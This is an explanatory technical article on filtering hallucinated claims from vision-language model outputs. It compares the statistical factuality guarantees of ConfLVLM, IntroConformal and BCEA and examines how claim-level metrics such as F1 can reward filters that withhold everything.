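# Hallucination control in vision-language models: the cost of abstaining and the measurement of claim-level discrimination

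## What are claims, hallucinations and abstentions in a vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text prompt and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, draft radiology reports and read invoices. Some of the statements the models write have no support in the image, and researchers call these hallucinations. Hallucination control covers the methods that prevent, correct or remove them. One family of methods splits a finished answer into single claims, scores each claim, and withholds those that score below a threshold. A strict enough threshold can remove nearly all the errors, but it also removes correct claims. How many correct claims the user loses depends on how well the scores separate supported claims from hallucinated ones.

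### How a VLM turns an image into text

Most VLMs join an image model to a language model. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe the usual design in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*. A visual encoder turns the image into numerical features. A projection network converts those features into "visual tokens", which have the same format as the language model's own tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model then uses the visual tokens and the prompt to produce the answer one token at a time. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that recurs throughout this research, combines the CLIP encoder with the Vicuna language model.

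For a prompt X, visual tokens V and an answer Y with tokens y₁ to yₘ, the model assigns the probability

p(Y | X, V) = p(y₁ | X, V) × p(y₂ | X, V, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | X, V, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

Every factor depends on the prompt and all the text so far, as well as the image. The language model has learned strong patterns in which words go together, so a sentence can be very probable and still be false of the image.

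Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, built test images to exploit those regularities. They took photographs of objects that usually appear together, erased one object with an image editor, and asked about it. For example, one question about a skateboard without wheels asks what material the wheels are made of. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from 2026, answered 48.0% of the questions in this task correctly. Because the questions are deliberately misleading, this figure does not estimate everyday accuracy. Weak perception causes other errors. *Watch Closely* (2025) links these to objects that fill only a small part of the image and to the shrinking share of image information as an answer grows longer.

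Researchers disagree about whether the vision or the language half of the system causes more errors, and the answer may differ by type of error. *NoLan* (2026) found that when LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in answering whether an object was present, the visual encoder on its own could detect the object's presence or absence with high accuracy, so the full model had failed to use available information. For attributes such as colour and material, *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) reports that when the model wrongly answered "yes", the signal from the image explained the error better than the model's leaning without a real image did. A score that only detects reliance on language would miss errors of this second kind.

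Diffusion VLMs start with a masked answer and fill it in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. They hallucinate too. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Token Commits*, studied captions of photographs and found that in 77.7% of mentions of hallucinated objects, the object was already the model's stable preference before the word appeared.

### Kinds of hallucination

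Li and colleagues sort errors into five kinds: a wrong or invented object, a wrong attribute, a wrong spatial relation, a wrong action or interaction, and a wrong number. Their instructions to the model that labels claims include an example image of two orange cats. The claim that there are several cute cats is acceptable, but the claim that there are three cats is a count error. "One cat is orange, the others are black" gets both the count and an attribute wrong, and a claim that there is a dog behind the cats invents an object.

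Other papers define these categories differently. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts number and position as attributes, while *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) counts actions and quantities as attributes and position as a relation. "Attribute hallucination rates" from different papers may therefore measure quite different things.

Kinds of claim also differ in difficulty. Wang and colleagues built 8,000 yes/no propositions from annotated photographs and tested five diffusion VLMs on most of them. Accuracy reached 90% on whether an object exists but fell sharply on counts and relations. One model, MMaDA-Base, answered "yes" to 64% of the false counts and 62% of the false relations. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a conventional left-to-right model, showed the same pattern. Many hallucination tests cover only whether objects exist, so a good result on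 them is weak evidence about the rest of a description.

### From an answer to scored claims

A claim is one checkable statement extracted from a model's answer. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) work through an example in *IntroConformal*, in which they asked LLaVA-1.5 for a detailed description of a photograph of a pizza. The answer mentions a dining table, a pizza with olives and meat on a white plate, a wine glass, a few cups, a fork and a knife. It also mentions a person in the background, whose presence it gives as a sign that the diners have company, and ends by describing a cosy atmosphere, two bowls and a bottle.

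A language model splits the text into claims, following written instructions. Li and colleagues ask for short, independent, self-contained claims. Atabuzzaman and colleagues print stricter instructions, which require one fact per claim and forbid pronouns, added inferences, and evaluative remarks that cannot be checked against the image. They also remove hedges, so "there might be a bottle" becomes "there is a bottle" and a model gets no credit for expressing doubt. *HalLoc* (2025) uses a finer unit than the claim, marking hallucinations token by token.

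Splitting an answer into claims can lose content before any filter runs. The pizza answer yields six claims, none of which covers the meat, fork, knife, bowls or bottle. A system that rebuilds the answer from its claims drops these details without scoring them.

Next, an annotator compares each claim with the image and labels it supported or hallucinated. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as the annotator, and any labeling mistakes carry over into the threshold. The boundary between the two labels can be unclear for statements about mood. The pizza answer's "cozy and inviting atmosphere" counts as supported, though Atabuzzaman and colleagues call it borderline. In their other example, a photograph of three baseball players, a remark about camaraderie counts as hallucinated.

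Labels are available only for test and calibration data. For a new image, the system relies on a score, a number that should be higher when a claim looks better supported. Atabuzzaman and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5 the image again with one claim and asked whether the claim was true. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The filter asserts a claim if its score reaches the threshold, here 0.940.

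| Claim | Score | Label | Outcome at 0.940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dining table with a pizza on a white plate | 0.967 | Supported | Asserted |
| Olives on the pizza | 0.943 | Supported | Asserted |
| A wine glass on the table | 0.927 | Supported | Withheld |
| A cosy, inviting atmosphere | 0.827 | Supported (borderline) | Withheld |
| A few cups on the table | 0.696 | Hallucinated | Withheld |
| A person partly visible in the background | 0.385 | Hallucinated | Withheld |

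Both hallucinated claims are removed, and so are two of the four supported ones. The user learns that there is a pizza with olives on a table. The answer no longer mentions the cups, which were hallucinated, or the wine glass, which is in the image.

Retention is the share of claims that the system still asserts after filtering, in this example two of six, or 33%. Selective risk is the share of asserted claims that are hallucinated. Filtering reduced it from two of six to zero of two. In *Look Again Before You Abstain*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write both quantities as probabilities over many claims. With a score s and a threshold τ, retention is Pr[s ≥ τ] and selective risk is Pr[hallucinated | s ≥ τ].

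A lower threshold would have kept the claim about the wine glass. Within this answer, the score ranks every supported claim above every hallucinated one, and a threshold of 0.75 would have made no mistakes. But the filter applies one threshold to all images, and 0.75 would have kept the claim about camaraderie in the baseball photograph, which scored 0.882. A threshold of 0.90 would have worked for both images, losing only the remark about atmosphere. The calibration procedure set the threshold at 0.940 because it has to limit the error rate across 400 labelled images, with a margin for chance. The filter can therefore remove a supported claim because other images raised the threshold.

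### Three ways of withholding

Abstention is the general word for withholding, and it covers three acts that affect a user differently.

Filtering withholds individual claims and keeps the rest, as in the pizza example, and the user may not notice. Li and colleagues have a language model merge the remaining claims into one cohesive statement, without instructing it to mention what is missing. If the description doesn't include a wine glass, the user can't tell from it whether the filter removed the mention of one or the table never had one.

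A response is empty when every claim in the answer scores below the threshold and is removed. At a threshold of 0.97, the pizza answer would be empty, since its best claim scores 0.967. At a threshold of 0.940, a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's answers on the test photographs were empty. Li and colleagues and Atabuzzaman and colleagues both assign an empty response an error of zero. Li and colleagues justify this by their focus on factuality, and they explicitly set aside the omission of information. Under this rule, a system can always lower its measured error by returning nothing.

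When a model refuses, it declines to answer the whole question. Suppose a user asks whether there is a wine glass on the table, and the model replies that it cannot tell. The user at least knows that an answer is missing and can look for it elsewhere, but loses any part of the answer that would have been right. A system can also refuse before it drafts an answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that may decline to predict, describes designs in which a separate component screens the input before the predictor runs. A claim filter can run only after the model has written something, because it scores the claims in that text.

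### Two words with several meanings

Papers use "coverage" for two quantities that can move in opposite directions, so published figures are easy to misread. Li and colleagues use it for the share of responses whose error stays within a set tolerance. The user chooses a target for this share, and a clearer name for that target is the guarantee level. Xu and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of claims that the system asserts, which is retention. A filter that withholds every claim has 100% coverage by the first definition and 0% by the second.

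"Abstention" is used just as inconsistently. Atabuzzaman and colleagues define the abstention rate as the frequency of empty responses. Xu and colleagues report that a filter had to abstain on more than 80% of claims to keep selective risk below 5%, and they compare it with a model that refuses four out of five questions. These are different events, because a filter can withhold 80% of claims without ever returning an empty response or refusing a question.

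An error rate also depends on whether it counts claims or responses. Li and colleagues state in their abstract that their method cut the error rate of LLaVA-1.5's *claims* from 87.8% to 10.0%, but their results show that 87.8% is the share of *responses* with at least one error. By that measure, the pizza answer counts as one erroneous response, although two thirds of its claims are supported.

### Selective prediction and its price

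The idea of letting a machine decline to answer is much older than VLMs. Chow (1957), working on character recognition, weighted errors, rejections and correct recognitions separately and looked for the best system under those weights. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived a general relation between error and rejection rates. That relation assumes full knowledge of the underlying probabilities, which is rarely available in real problems (*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, 2010), so a practical system needs a score to stand in for them.

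Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the approach to deep networks and called it selective prediction. Their selective classifier combines a classifier f with a selection function g. It outputs f(x) when g(x) = 1 and "don't know" when g(x) = 0. The function g compares a confidence score with a threshold. The score only has to rank right answers above wrong ones, so it does not have to be a true probability. The wine glass's 0.927 should likewise be read as a ranking score, not as a 92.7% chance that the glass exists.

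On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their network classified about 93.5% of the images correctly when it had to answer every time. With a target of at most 1% error, the selective version answered on 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. These figures imply that abstaining also lost correct answers, since the network would have classified roughly three quarters of the declined images correctly.

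Claim filtering applies the same idea within a single answer and faces the same trade-off. Raising the threshold tends to lower selective risk and never raises retention. If the score separates supported claims from hallucinated ones well, most of the claims removed are hallucinated. If the score is no better than chance, the filter removes both kinds at the same rate, and the system can meet a strict error limit only by removing almost every claim. A low error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much correct content was lost. For example, Lumina-DiMOO, another model that Wang and colleagues tested, accepted only 0.2% of false counts but also rejected 95.4% of true ones.

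## What does a statistical guarantee of factuality promise?

In the pizza example, a calibration procedure chose the threshold of 0.940 so that an error limit would hold on new images. Researchers who study claim filtering all describe their methods as guaranteeing factuality, but they limit different kinds of error. Li and colleagues limit how often a response contains too much error. Atabuzzaman and colleagues limit the average share of hallucinated claims per response, and Xu and colleagues limit selective risk, the share of hallucinated claims among those asserted. A filter can meet one of these limits and miss another by a wide margin. Calibrating a claim filter this way came from work on text-only language models.

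### Conformal factuality in text models

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single guess with a set of candidate answers that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. It suits problems with few possible answers. An image classifier, for example, can return "cat or lynx". For free text, the set of all acceptable answers is too large to compute or read.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, avoided this problem by letting one output stand for a whole set. The set for an output y contains every statement that entails y:

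E(y) = {y′ : y′ entails y}.

Each output corresponds to the set of statements that entail it, and the output is correct exactly when the truth is in that set. Suppose that Abraham Lincoln's true birthplace is "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". That statement entails "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" but not "Lincoln was born in Idaho", so only the first output is correct. Vaguer outputs have larger sets, so a system can raise its chance of being correct by making its output less specific.

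In practice, the system shortens its answer by deleting claims. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write an answer, split it into claims, and merge the claims that scored at least a threshold t. In one of their examples, the answer gives Lincoln's birthplace as Idaho, his office, and what he was best known for. Deleting the birthplace leaves a shorter, true answer. A high enough threshold deletes every claim, and the empty answer counts as correct because every statement entails it.

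With Y* as the truth and α as the permitted error rate, the guarantee is

P(Y* ∈ E(output)) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, every claim left in the answer is true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) restates this condition by treating the truth as a set of claims and accepting an asserted claim if some claims in that set together imply it.

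This guarantee holds for any score, including random numbers, which Mohri and Hashimoto used as a baseline. The quality of the score affects only how much the filter deletes. Their best practical score counted how often a claim recurred in five additional answers to the same prompt. Filtering with this score raised the share of GPT-4 biographies without a false claim from about a quarter to about 80%, and kept around half of the claims. On everyday search questions, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

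The guarantee also depends on the step that merges the remaining claims into prose. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that this step neither adds nor removes a claim, and suggest showing users the list of claims so they can check this. The same caution applies when a language model rewrites the output of a VLM filter, because the labels and scores were assigned to the original claims, not to the new sentences.

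### ConfLVLM: a limit on the share of bad responses

Li and colleagues carried this approach over to images in a method they call ConfLVLM. Its guarantee has two settings, a tolerance λ and an error rate α:

P(L(Y*, I) ≤ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

Here Y* is the filtered response, I is the image and L is the response's total loss. For photographs, each invented or misidentified object adds 3 to the loss and every other error adds 1. With λ = 0 and α = 0.1, at least 90% of responses contain no hallucinated claim. With λ = 3, a response may contain one invented or misidentified object, or three errors of other kinds, and still count as acceptable.

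The guarantee therefore concerns whole responses. An overview figure in the published paper describes the setting λ = 0, α = 0.1 as "Claim is factual with 90% probability", but the theorem does not imply this probability for a single claim, since the bad responses may be much longer than the good ones.

Calibration starts by finding a minimum safe threshold for each labelled response, which is the lowest threshold that brings its loss within the tolerance:

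S = inf{τ : L(claims scoring above τ) ≤ λ}.

With λ = 0, the minimum safe threshold is the score of the highest-scoring hallucinated claim, because ConfLVLM keeps only claims that score strictly above the threshold. Li and colleagues used different scores from the one in the pizza example, but the example's numbers illustrate the rule. The pizza answer's two hallucinated claims scored 0.696 and 0.385, so its minimum safe threshold is 0.696. For the baseball photograph, it is 0.882, the score of the remark about camaraderie. With λ = 3, the pizza answer could keep one invented object, and its minimum safe threshold would drop to 0.385.

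The procedure then sorts these thresholds across the n calibration images from smallest to largest and picks the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Li and colleagues used 400 calibration images, so with α = 0.1 the rank is 401 × 0.9 = 360.9, which rounds up to 361. The filter applies the 361st smallest threshold to every new image. This method is called split conformal calibration because the calibration examples are separate from the data that trained the model.

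The proof adds the new image's minimum safe threshold, which nobody can observe, to the 400 known ones. If the images are exchangeable, the new number is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 401. It is therefore no larger than the 361st smallest calibration value, which the filter uses as its threshold, with probability 361/401, or 90.02%. When this happens, the filter's threshold is at least as high as the new image requires. Raising a threshold can only remove claims, and removing claims cannot raise the total loss, so the response is within tolerance.

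The same reasoning shows that, if no two thresholds are equal, the probability of an acceptable response is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For a 90% target and 400 calibration images, this limit is 90.25%, so the procedure is barely more cautious than the user asked for. A 90% guarantee needs only nine calibration examples.

The 90% is an average in two ways, one of which is across images. If four fifths of the photographs showed kitchens and 96% of those responses were acceptable, the guarantee would still hold with only 66% of the other responses acceptable, because the overall rate would be 90%. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of health care, where a hospital may need the guarantee to hold for each group of patients.

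The guarantee also averages over calibration sets. A particular set of 400 images may be unusually easy, which makes the threshold too low for all later images. Mohri and Hashimoto split 50 labelled examples per dataset into random halves 1,000 times. The average result closely matched the target, but the standard deviation across splits was about 0.09. Part of that variation comes from testing on only 25 examples.

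Li and colleagues varied the calibration set from 50 to 400 images for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, an open VLM, with 50 random splits at each size. The average share of acceptable responses stayed at the target, and the share of filtered claims did not change. Larger sets only reduced the variation. These results match the theory. With 50 images, the procedure takes the 46th smallest threshold, which gives an average guarantee of 46/51, or 90.2%, almost the same as with 400. But the true rate varies more between small calibration sets. Its calculated standard deviation, assuming distinct thresholds, is about 4.1 percentage points at 50 images and 1.5 points at 400.

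### IntroConformal: a limit on the average hallucinated share

A user may care less about whether a response is perfect than about how much of it is wrong. Atabuzzaman and colleagues therefore measure the hallucinated share of each response. For response k and threshold τ,

rₖ(τ) = hallucinated claims asserted ÷ all claims asserted,

with rₖ(τ) = 0 for an empty response. IntroConformal bounds R(τ), the expected value of this share over new images.

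The ranking argument behind ConfLVLM does not carry over directly, because a higher threshold can raise the share of hallucinated claims. Suppose a response has two supported claims, scoring 0.80 and 0.95, and a hallucinated one scoring 0.90. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removes a supported claim, so the hallucinated share rises from one third to one half. Mohri and Hashimoto had the same problem in a variant that tolerates a fixed fraction of false claims. They counted a threshold as safe only if all higher ones were safe too, which keeps the ranking argument valid. Atabuzzaman and colleagues instead test each candidate threshold separately.

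Each test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to fall below its expected value. Let R̂(τ) be the average hallucinated share on n calibration images. For one threshold fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(τ) ≤ R̂(τ) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With n = 400 and δ = 0.1, the second term is 0.054, so a threshold passes a test at 0.10 if its observed average is at most 0.10 − 0.054 = 0.046. The procedure picks the lowest threshold that passes because that threshold removes the fewest claims.

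This choice creates a problem. Each unsafe threshold has up to a 10% chance of passing by luck, and a search through thousands of thresholds for the lowest one that passes tends to find the lucky ones. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing δ by the number of tests, m. Atabuzzaman and colleagues allow for up to 50 claims in each of 400 responses, and use every distinct claim score as a candidate, so m is at most 20,000. The margin grows to

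√(ln(20,000/0.1) / 800) = 0.124.

They kept the original test at 0.10 and weakened the conclusion by the difference between the two margins:

α′ = 0.10 + 0.124 − 0.054 = 0.170.

A target of 0.10 therefore becomes a guarantee of 0.170. With probability at least 90% over the draw of the calibration set, the average hallucinated share is at most 17.0%. The paper also expresses this as at least 83% of retained claims being factual in expectation. The bound is on the average across responses, not on the pool of all retained claims as that wording suggests, so a response with one claim counts as much as a response with twenty.

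#### Why 400 images cannot certify 0.10 this way

Even a threshold with no observed errors on the 400 images would have a bound of 0.124, the corrected margin, so this method cannot certify 0.10 at that sample size (arithmetic). The step-by-step algorithm in the paper's appendix leads to the same result. It treats the user's input as the level to guarantee and subtracts 0.070 from it, which turns 0.10 into an internal target of 0.030. No threshold can meet that target because the margin for a single test is already 0.054, so a user who entered 0.10 would get only empty responses.

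With 20,000 thresholds and no observed error, certifying an error of at most 0.10 takes at least 611 images. If the number of thresholds grows with the data, at 50 per image, the minimum is 634. With a more realistic observed error of 0.05, the minimum for 20,000 thresholds rises to 2,442 images (calculated).

Much of this margin comes from using the simple form of Hoeffding's inequality, which applies the same margin whether the observed error is near 0 or near one half, although averages near 0 vary much less. A sharper version, based on relative entropy, covers the same kind of data. With 400 images and 20,000 thresholds, it gives a bound of 0.030 when the observed error is zero. At an observed error of 0.046, the highest that passes the published test, it gives 0.117 instead of 0.170. It would certify an error of at most 0.10 for any threshold with an observed error of up to about 0.035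 (own calculation). The data could therefore support a stronger guarantee than the published one, though a filter held to 0.035 might have to remove more claims.

ConfLVLM's calibration also gives a stronger bound on the average hallucinated share than IntroConformal's. With λ = 0, at most 10% of responses contain an error on average. A response's hallucinated share is zero if it has no errors and at most one otherwise, so the average share is also at most 10%. This result is an average over calibration sets, whereas IntroConformal's bound holds for at least 90% of them. ConfLVLM's bound is still stronger when held to the same standard. For about 90% of calibration sets of 400 images, at most about 12% of responses would contain an error, so the average hallucinated share would also be at most about 12% (arithmetic).

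The measured results are better than 17.0%. For LLaVA-1.5 on 100 test photographs, the average hallucinated share after filtering was 5.4%, and 91% of responses contained no hallucinated claim. These figures imply that in the nine responses with an error, about 60% of the remaining claims were hallucinated on average (5.4% ÷ 9%). The average share can therefore be low even when a few responses are mostly wrong.

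#### The effect of calibration size

Atabuzzaman and colleagues also varied the calibration set from 50 to 400 images. On photographs of everyday scenes, empty responses became much rarer between 100 and 200 images and then levelled off, while the error rose towards its target. They conclude that about 200 images are enough for stable results. The table compares their method with ConfLVLM at a target error of 10%. All its figures are calculated, and the last column assumes up to 50 thresholds per image.

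| Calibration images | ConfLVLM: average guarantee level | ConfLVLM: standard deviation between calibration sets | IntroConformal: margin for one threshold | IntroConformal: guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 0.152 | No threshold can pass |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 0.107 | No threshold can pass |
| 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 0.076 | 0.194 |
| 400 | 90.0% | 1.5 points | 0.054 | 0.170 |

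With fewer than 116 calibration images, the margin for a single threshold exceeds 0.10, so the procedure as published has to withhold every claim. This is enough to explain the sharp change between 100 and 200 images. It also casts doubt on the paper's explanation for why LLaVA-1.5 had almost no error on fine-grained captions of birds, cars and dogs, even with small calibration sets. The paper attributes this to a stronger signal, but a filter that withholds every claim would have produced the same result.

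The same problem affects the paper's test of targets from 0.05 to 0.40, in which the measured error was below the target every time. With 400 images, no threshold can pass the test at a target of 0.05, because the margin is 0.054, which is larger than the target. Success at that target is therefore no evidence about the score. The paper also gives 0.170 as the guaranteed level for every calibration size, but the correction depends on the number of images, and at 200 images the level is about 0.194.

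### BCEA: a limit on selective risk

The method of Xu and colleagues, Budgeted Conformal Evidence Acquisition (BCEA), can take further views of the image before it scores a claim, but the form of the guarantee is the same without that step. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the chosen threshold τ̂ satisfies

Pr[hallucinated | s ≥ τ̂] ≤ α.

Each labelled claim is either hallucinated or not, so the number of errors among accepted claims follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The Clopper–Pearson limit uses that distribution exactly. Given k hallucinated claims among n accepted ones, it is the error rate p at which k or fewer errors would have only a small probability δ′:

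P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k) = δ′.

A true error rate above this limit would make the observed result less likely still.

Xu and colleagues test 17 thresholds, evenly spaced from −4 to 4, and set δ′ = δ/17. They fixed this grid before looking at any calibration scores. Their basic score is the average gain in a claim's log-likelihood per token when the model is given the real image instead of a black one. The procedure chooses the lowest threshold whose Clopper–Pearson limit is at most α and asserts nothing if none qualifies.

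The proof starts with a single fixed threshold, where the accepted claims are independent draws, each hallucinated with a probability equal to the selective risk. If that risk exceeds α, the threshold is unsafe, and it passes with probability at most δ/17. The probability that any unsafe threshold passes is therefore at most 17 × δ/17 = δ. This bound holds whichever passing threshold the procedure picks, and whether or not the risk falls steadily as the threshold rises.

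When no accepted claim is hallucinated, the limit has a simple form. A system with a true error rate of 5% accepts n claims without an error with probability 0.95ⁿ. To certify 5% at δ = 0.1, that probability must be no more than 0.1/17 = 0.00588, so

n ≥ ln(0.00588) / ln(0.95) = 100.1.

For a limit of 5%, the filter thus needs 101 accepted calibration claims with no errors, or 142 with one error. A limit of 10% requires 49 error-free claims, and a limit of 20% requires 24. If there were only one threshold to test, 45 error-free claims would be enough for a limit of 5%. All of these figures are calculated.

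These are counts of accepted claims, so the calibration set has to be larger, by an amount that depends on the score. In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues randomly split 3,000 claims about whether an object is present into equal calibration and test sets, and repeated the split 300 times. Without further views of the image, the filter accepted 14% of claims under a 5% risk limit, 23% under a 10% limit and 28% under a 20% limit. Measured risk on the test set never exceeded the limit.

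With about 500 images per model, the same procedure certified almost nothing. Without further views, retention under a 10% limit was zero to two decimal places for all four VLMs. About 250 claims were available for calibration, so certification required at least 49 of them, a fifth of the total, to score above a grid threshold with no hallucinations among them (our calculation).

#### What searching costs

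Searching over more settings also lowers retention, even if the score and the data stay the same. In one comparison, Xu and colleagues applied the correction for 119 tests (17 thresholds in each of seven versions of the method) to the filter without further views. Its retention under the 5% limit fell from 14% to 4%. The correction also raises the number of error-free claims required from 101 to 139 (calculated here).

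Leaving out the correction lets the filter keep more claims but gives up the guarantee. Under a 5% limit, a variant of BCEA that scans all the calibration scores with no allowance for the number of tests asserted 32% of claims, compared with 7% for the corrected version, but its measured risk exceeded 5% in 21% of the splits. Another variant, which used the observed error directly with no margin, exceeded the limit in 55% of the splits. Some of these cases may reflect chance in the test half, as Xu and colleagues point out, but that would not explain the difference from the corrected version, which never exceeded the limit.

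A stricter δ has a comparatively small effect because δ enters the calculation through a logarithm. Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number of error-free claims needed for a 5% limit from 101 to 146 (by calculation). In a version of BCEA that chose its further views with an image–text model, the same change reduced retention under a 10% limit from 23% to 19%.

#### One claim per image

Claims about the same photograph are not independent. If a model misreads a blurred kitchen, several of its claims may be wrong together, so ten such claims carry less information than ten claims from different images. Xu and colleagues therefore keep one claim per image wherever they state an exact guarantee. When LLaVA-1.5 wrote its own captions, they randomly picked one object mentioned in each caption.

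Sampling one claim per caption makes the binomial calculation valid, but it also gives short and long captions equal influence. The exact guarantee therefore does not bound the overall error rate of a system that filters every claim in every caption. That rate may be different, particularly if hallucinations are more common in long captions.

### Thresholds taken from the calibration scores

Xu and colleagues require a grid of candidate thresholds that does not depend on the calibration sample, whereas Atabuzzaman and colleagues take their candidate thresholds from the calibration scores. The usual Bonferroni correction covers a list of tests fixed in advance. If a threshold equals the score of a claim in response 17, for example, that response partly determines the test and also supplies data for it, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to the average used in the test.

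IntroConformal's guarantee therefore needs a further argument, which the published derivation does not include. One way to supply it is to leave out the response that set the threshold. The other 399 responses are independent of that response, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average. The bound must still allow for up to 20,000 thresholds, and putting the omitted response back changes the average very little. This calculation gives a guaranteed level of 0.1701, compared with 0.1699 from the published formula, and both round to 0.170.

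This repair works only because each threshold depends on a single response, so it would not cover a scoring rule tuned on the whole calibration set. Xu and colleagues' method takes further views only when a claim's first score falls within a borderline band. If quantiles of the calibration scores defined that band, each calibration claim would influence how the system scored all the others. To avoid this, they set the bands as fixed numbers in advance.

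A fixed grid also needs a smaller margin if it tests fewer thresholds. With 400 images and no observed error, the simple form of Hoeffding's inequality can certify a limit of 0.10 for at most 298 thresholds. With 17 thresholds, the margin would be 0.080, and IntroConformal could certify 0.10 whenever the observed error was below about 0.020 (arithmetic). But the best threshold may lie between two grid points. BCEA's grid points are half a unit apart, so a filter that would be safe at 0.1 may have to use 0.5 and lose the claims that score between them.

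### How the guarantees differ

Three invented sets of ten responses show how much the measures can differ. All the percentages are calculated from these sets, and the last column weights every asserted claim equally.

| Ten responses | Responses without an error | Average hallucinated share | Hallucinated share of all asserted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine assert one supported claim each; one asserts ten hallucinated claims | 90% | 10% | 53% |
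| Each asserts nine supported claims and one hallucinated claim | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Nine assert one hallucinated claim each; one asserts 91 supported claims | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The first set would satisfy ConfLVLM's 90% guarantee, although most of the claims a user reads are false. In the second set, every response contains an error, yet the average share of false claims is within IntroConformal's limit. The third set has a low error rate across all claims, but nine of the ten users receive no true claims.

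The right limit depends on how people use the text. If one false finding spoils a radiology report, the share of reports without an error is the natural quantity to control. If a system extracts separate facts from many images into a database, the error rate among the stored facts matters more, and the calibration claims should be drawn in the same proportions as the facts the system will store.

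None of these guarantees limits how many supported claims the filter removes. The table below gives their other differences, using the main published settings.

| | ConfLVLM | IntroConformal | BCEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | Share of responses whose total loss exceeds the tolerance | Average hallucinated share per response | Selective risk of single claims |
| Limit | 10% of responses | 17.0% | 5%, 10% or 20% |
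| What it averages over | New images and calibration sets together | New images, with equal weight for each response | Asserted claims, sampled one per image |
| Chance that the calibration set misleads | Included in the average | At most 10% | At most 10% |
| Assumption about the data | Exchangeable images | Independent images from one distribution | Independent claims from one distribution |
| Other errors left unbounded | How wrong the bad responses are; the error rate for any one kind of image | The share of responses with an error; the average share among non-empty responses alone | The number of errors in one response; the error rate when all claims from each image count |

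## How is the ability to tell supported claims from hallucinated ones measured?

Random scores can satisfy every guarantee in the previous section, so a filter that meets its error limit may still be unable to tell supported claims from hallucinated ones. Papers measure this ability separately, at the claim level. Two of the most common measures, the true positive rate and F1, can be high for a filter that removes every claim. ConfLVLM's published F1 values are almost identical to what that filter would score.

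### Five measures on twelve claims

The answers about the pizza and baseball photographs contain twelve claims. Four of the six baseball claims are supported, with scores from 0.947 to 0.972. The two hallucinated ones, that each player holds a bat and that the scene captures camaraderie, score 0.619 and 0.882. Across both answers, the filter removes all four hallucinated claims and two of the eight supported ones at the threshold of 0.940.

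These papers use "hallucinated" as the positive class, much as a medical test result is called positive when it indicates disease. A true positive is a hallucinated claim that the filter removes, and a false positive is a supported claim that it removes.

| Measure | Definition | Value for the twelve claims | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | Hallucinated claims removed ÷ all hallucinated claims | 4/4 = 1.00 | Every supported claim |
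| False positive rate (FPR) | Supported claims removed ÷ all supported claims | 2/8 = 0.25 | Every hallucinated claim |
| Precision | Hallucinated claims removed ÷ all claims removed | 4/6 = 0.67 | Every claim that the user still sees |
| F1 | 2 × precision × TPR ÷ (precision + TPR) | 0.80 | Supported claims that the filter kept |
| AUROC | Share of supported–hallucinated pairs in which the supported claim scores higher | 31/32 = 0.97 | The threshold in use |

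The one pair in the wrong order is the pizza's cosy atmosphere (0.827, supported) and the players' camaraderie (0.882, hallucinated).

Precision is the share of claims removed by the filter that were hallucinated. For LLaVA-1.5 with verification probability, the Yes/No score from the pizza example, Atabuzzaman and colleagues report a precision of 0.414, so 41% of the removed claims were hallucinated and the other 59% were supported. Precision doesn't measure the accuracy of the remaining text. About 96% of the claims in that text were supported, by the calculation later in this section.

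F1 combines precision and TPR, so it inherits the same gap. Written as counts, it is

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP and FP are the true and false positives and FN is the number of hallucinated claims that the filter missed. The supported claims that reach the user appear nowhere in the formula, although they are what the user wanted from the answer.

### A filter that removes everything

Let h be the base rate, the share of all claims that are hallucinated. A filter that removes everything catches every hallucinated claim, so its TPR is 1. Its precision is h, because the removed claims are simply all the claims. Its F1 is therefore

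F1 = 2h ÷ (1 + h).

For the twelve claims, h is one third and F1 is 0.50. At a base rate of 60%, the same useless filter would have an F1 of 0.75. Readers need the base rate to interpret an F1 value, but the tables of claim-level results in ConfLVLM and IntroConformal don't include it.

Li and colleagues also compared ConfLVLM with a different baseline, a random filter that drops each claim with probability 0.1. For LLaVA-1.5, ConfLVLM had a TPR of 0.953 and an F1 of 0.504, compared with 0.104 and 0.158 for the random filter. They describe these as improvements of roughly 9 and 3.2 times. But ConfLVLM removed about 91% of the claims, while the random filter removed only about 10%. A random filter that also removed 91% would have had a TPR of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.48 (calculated from the reported figures).

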